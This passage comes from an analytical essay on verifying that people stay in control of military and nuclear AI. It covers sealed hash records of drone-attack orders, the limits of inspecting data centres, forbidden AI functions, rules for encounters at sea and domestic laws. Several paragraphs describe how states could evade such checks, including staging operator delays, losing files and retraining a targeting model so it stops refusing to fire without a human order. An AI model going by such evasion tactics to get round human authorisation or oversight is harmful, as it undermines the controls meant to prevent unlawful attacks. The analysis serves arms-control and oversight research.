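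A government that learned of a breach from a spy might also be unable to reveal it without endangering the spy. Patton and Podvig note that disputes over compliance are harder to settle when the accuser will not disclose the basis for its conclusion. A state might automate its own forces because of secret intelligence, but such intelligence is less useful for rallying other countries against the violator.

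### A sealed record of each authorisation

Because nobody can rule out a hidden autonomous mode, Gubrud and Altmann propose that a state should be able to prove, after a disputed attack, that a person ordered it. Their scheme relies on a hash, a cryptographic fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. A device at the operator's console would calculate the hash and record the time. They call the device a "glass box" because anyone could examine its design.

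Imagine a treaty that requires a person to authorise every attack, and an operator who is flying an armed drone near a border.

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:10 | The operator selects a truck on her screen | Video of the screen and of her hands on the controls |
| 14:03:22 | She orders an attack | Her command, with codes from physical keys identifying her and her commander |
| 14:03:22 | The glass box seals the file | The fingerprint and the time |
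| 14:03:25 | The drone fires | The time of firing, in a second box on the drone |
| 14:03:26 | The console sends the fingerprint to the drone | The same fingerprint in the second box |
| The next month | Inspectors visit the base | A copy of the fingerprint, held by an international organisation |

The drone's owner keeps the file. Two months after the attack, the neighbouring state says that the truck was an ambulance and that nobody was controlling the drone. The organisation asks for the file and recalculates its fingerprint. If this matches the copy from the base, the owner has not altered the file since the attack, for example by editing the video to add an operator. The times show that the order came three seconds before the shot, and the fingerprint on the drone shows that the drone was in contact with that console.

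Of all these methods, sealed records do the most to ease the trade-off between transparency and security. The organisation holds only meaningless strings of characters until there is a dispute. The owner then opens the file on one attack and can choose which verified details to reveal. Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that such records, combined with routine inspections and national intelligence, would make cheating too risky to be worthwhile. That seems optimistic, since a government that is losing a war might accept the risk.

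### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the file, but the file could have been false from the start. An army could also train its soldiers to press the button whenever a light came on, and its records would still be in order. In the example, the video would show what was on the operator's screen and that she took 12 seconds, but not whether she understood what she saw. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment or on data that a machine had already processed, a standard that few modern forces could meet.

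An investigator might learn more from many records together. If operators had approved 1,000 recommendations in a row after an average of three seconds each, the investigator could reasonably conclude that the software was choosing the targets. But an army that expected this test could tell its operators to wait 15 seconds and reject a few targets at random. Showing an investigator so many records would also reveal the army's tactics.

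The evidence would also have gaps. Many attack drones destroy themselves, which would destroy the box on board. Jamming could stop the console from sending its fingerprint. A state could keep some drones off the treaty's register or claim that it had lost a file. The organisation could treat every missing file as a breach, but that would punish some honest states for bad luck. Inspectors would also have trouble visiting bases during a war, when most disputed attacks would occur.

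The scheme works only for a promise that a person will authorise each attack. The swarm that destroyed 12 tanks after losing contact with its commander would have only one human order on file, the order to launch it.

Opening the record after a nuclear launch would be too late to help anyone. States could instead seal the records of false alarms and occasionally open an old one to show that an officer had questioned the warning, although this might reveal what causes their sensors to give false warnings. Gubrud and Altmann accept that weapons of strategic importance may need stronger measures.

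A state could try this without a treaty by publishing the fingerprints of its files and letting a public lottery choose which file to open, as Patton and Podvig propose for missile silos. If 5% of the files were false, 20 draws would have about a 64% chance of including at least one, though someone would still have to recognise it as false. The US Senate committee's draft would require weapons to record how they select targets, so the United States may soon have much of the necessary data.

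### Why checks on AI development answer a different question

Researchers have given much more attention to verifying how states develop AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how to locate AI chips, confirm that data centres are not training a model above an agreed size, and check that the model a state submits for testing is the one it uses. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Many of the technical tools do not exist yet, but Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections of data centres could often substitute for them.

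None of these methods would show who decided on a strike. Baker and colleagues focus on activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, while a drone may need only one small chip. A perfect record of a training run would show which model a state had built, but not whether an officer approved its recommendation in a battle years later. The same model could suggest targets to a person and, later that day, attack them by itself.

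They could still support human control as part of a wider agreement. Two states might require any model used in a nuclear warning centre to pass agreed tests, and check that the model in use was the one that had passed. Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements, so a targeting model might refuse to fire without a human order. But its owner could train it to stop refusing. A rival would have to check which version each weapon was running, which again means inspecting the weapons.

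### Agreeing on definitions

Most current proposals aim for less than full verification. Several come from the Normandy P5 dialogue, held between 2022 and December 2024 among experts from the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, supported the talks and wrote its framework with one of the organisers, the Strategic Foresight Group. The framework is not an agreed position of the five countries. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the other organiser, reports that participants in the final round table expressed several conflicting views.

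The framework proposes adding AI to a glossary of nuclear terms that experts from the five governments have already prepared. Each government would also publish a nuclear doctrine explaining its use of AI. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research and advocacy group in Washington, likewise wants nuclear states to define their AI terms publicly. If two states agreed on what "in the loop" means, neither could excuse a breach by claiming it meant something else.

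Governments may prefer to keep that excuse. A vague promise lets a state look responsible without ruling out options it might want later, and according to the framework, none of the five yet knows clearly how it might integrate AI into nuclear command. Negotiators could easily settle on a definition loose enough to cover whatever each country already does. Officials from states without nuclear weapons have a different objection, Su and colleagues report. They worry privately that emphasising human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

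On 16 July 2026, Nobel laureates and other participants at a meeting in Rome adopted a declaration on AI and nuclear war. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* says that a declaration adopted in Chicago in 2025 had made more specific proposals on human control.

### Functions closed to AI

A list of forbidden functions would be harder to reinterpret than a general promise. It might prohibit AI from ordering a launch, raising the alert level or changing a missile's target, while allowing it to schedule maintenance. The Normandy framework would forbid systems that could start a pre-emptive strike because an algorithm predicted an attack. It would still allow AI to detect threats if officers had another source of information to compare with it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends technical talks on automated "firebreaks"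 that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, the association and two other organisations are working on a set of such policies and plan to test them in tabletop exercises.

Su and colleagues suggest starting with an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, since they believe none is yet in operation. They think the ban might have to cover every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because states could otherwise evade it by calling a system conventional. A ban this broad would be more useful but much harder for states to accept, as it would restrict aircraft and missiles that armed forces may want to automate for conventional war. Russia would also have to give up or redesign Poseidon, the nuclear-armed autonomous torpedo it is reportedly developing.

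The larger problem is that states will most readily forbid uses of AI they never intended. They are much less likely to forbid it in threat assessment, where it could do more harm but also offers more benefit. A list could also miss important software outside the command system. Saltini points out that supporting systems can affect escalation even when a state has put no AI into nuclear command. For example, an intelligence program might wrongly report that a rival's missile launchers were moving.

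Outsiders still could not see whether a state was respecting the list. But engineers and officers inside the country would know when an order crossed a clear line, and some might refuse or report it.

### Rules for encounters, after the model of 1972

American and Soviet warships often harassed each other during the 1960s, and some collided. On 25 May 1972, the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which limited how their navies behaved but not what weapons they had. Ships had to keep clear of each other. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. The two navies exchanged information about incidents and met every year to review the agreement. A second agreement in 1989 covered other dangerous activities, including harmful interference with command networks.

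Su and colleagues suggest that similar rules could govern AI in military systems. For instance, two states might agree that uncrewed boats must stay at least 500 metres from crewed warships and never point weapons at them. A captain could check the distance by radar without knowing whether a person or software was steering. This applies Vaynman and Volpe's advice to behaviour that a rival can see. States could build on a 2014 voluntary code for encounters at sea, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined.

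Such rules would make a machine's mistakes less dangerous but would not keep a person in control of it. They work best when both sides want to avoid trouble. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters from which the Soviet Union claimed the right to exclude them.

Some of the activities that Su and colleagues would like to regulate are also much harder to observe than a passing ship, because a captain cannot see an algorithm at work. They cite American, British and Australian tests of AI that analyses sonar data to track Chinese submarines, and a Chinese satellite, believed to carry AI processors, that photographed an American naval base. A submarine that announced its position to avoid a drone would also lose the concealment that protects it. The 1972 model is therefore most promising for surface ships and aircraft.

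States could report serious malfunctions through something like the US-China incident channel. Su and colleagues think a dedicated AI hotline could be especially relevant for India and Pakistan. A government could call to explain an unusual drone exercise beforehand, though a call would be little use to a government with 45 seconds to assess a missile. In an annex to the study by Bidgood and Revill, Rabia Akhtar argues from the two countries' experience that even unilateral steps that lead to no agreement can gain time and create "pockets of predictability".

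### Exchanges on testing

Rivals share an interest in each other's warning systems working properly, since a false alarm in one country could lead to an attack on the other. The Normandy framework recommends common standards for testing AI in nuclear command, national audits and regular technical meetings. It also suggests research on fail-safes, such as giving the same task to several algorithms trained on different data. The Arms Control Association calls for independent audits and for military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and that confidence-building measures could be a more realistic start.

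These exchanges involve the same trade-off as inspections. A report that a warning system raises more false alarms under a particular kind of jamming would show an enemy how to jam it. States could share their methods and keep the results secret, but then a rival would not know whether a system had passed, or even been tested. The framework concedes that demanding transparency about military algorithms may be "utopian".

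Testing software can show that it works, but not that a person makes the decisions. A good result could even strengthen the argument for removing the person. A state that has pledged to keep its officers in control should therefore test them together with the software and measure how often they catch its mistakes.

### Laws that bind the state making the promise

A government can also make its pledge firmer without a rival's agreement. In 2023, members of Congress introduced a bill to prohibit using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system, but it did not become law. Section 1638, which Congress passed the next year, only states a policy. A spending ban would have more force, because officials would break the law by paying for a prohibited system and auditors could look for the payments.

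Su and colleagues suggest that regulators could follow the European Union, which imposes stricter duties on riskier civilian uses of AI, and set higher standards for AI in nuclear systems, even in secret. Gubrud and Altmann would require soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. This could expose more breaches, especially if the law protected those who reported them.

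Bidgood and Revill draw on earlier unilateral measures to recommend that a state clearly explain the scope and limits of its promise, and show publicly that it has kept that promise whether or not its rivals respond. A state can follow much of this advice through domestic law, since a statute can define the forbidden act and require regular reports to the legislature.

The main weakness is that laws do not bind all governments equally. A Chinese planner could read an American statute, follow the hearings on it and notice a vote to repeal it, although he might still worry about secret exceptions or a president who ignored it in a war. An American planner would learn much less from a similar Chinese law, because the Communist Party controls the legislature, the courts and the armed forces. Members of Congress might ask why the United States should accept a restriction that China could quietly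 set aside. That objection is weak against a ban on letting software launch nuclear weapons, but much stronger against a law requiring a person to approve every drone attack.
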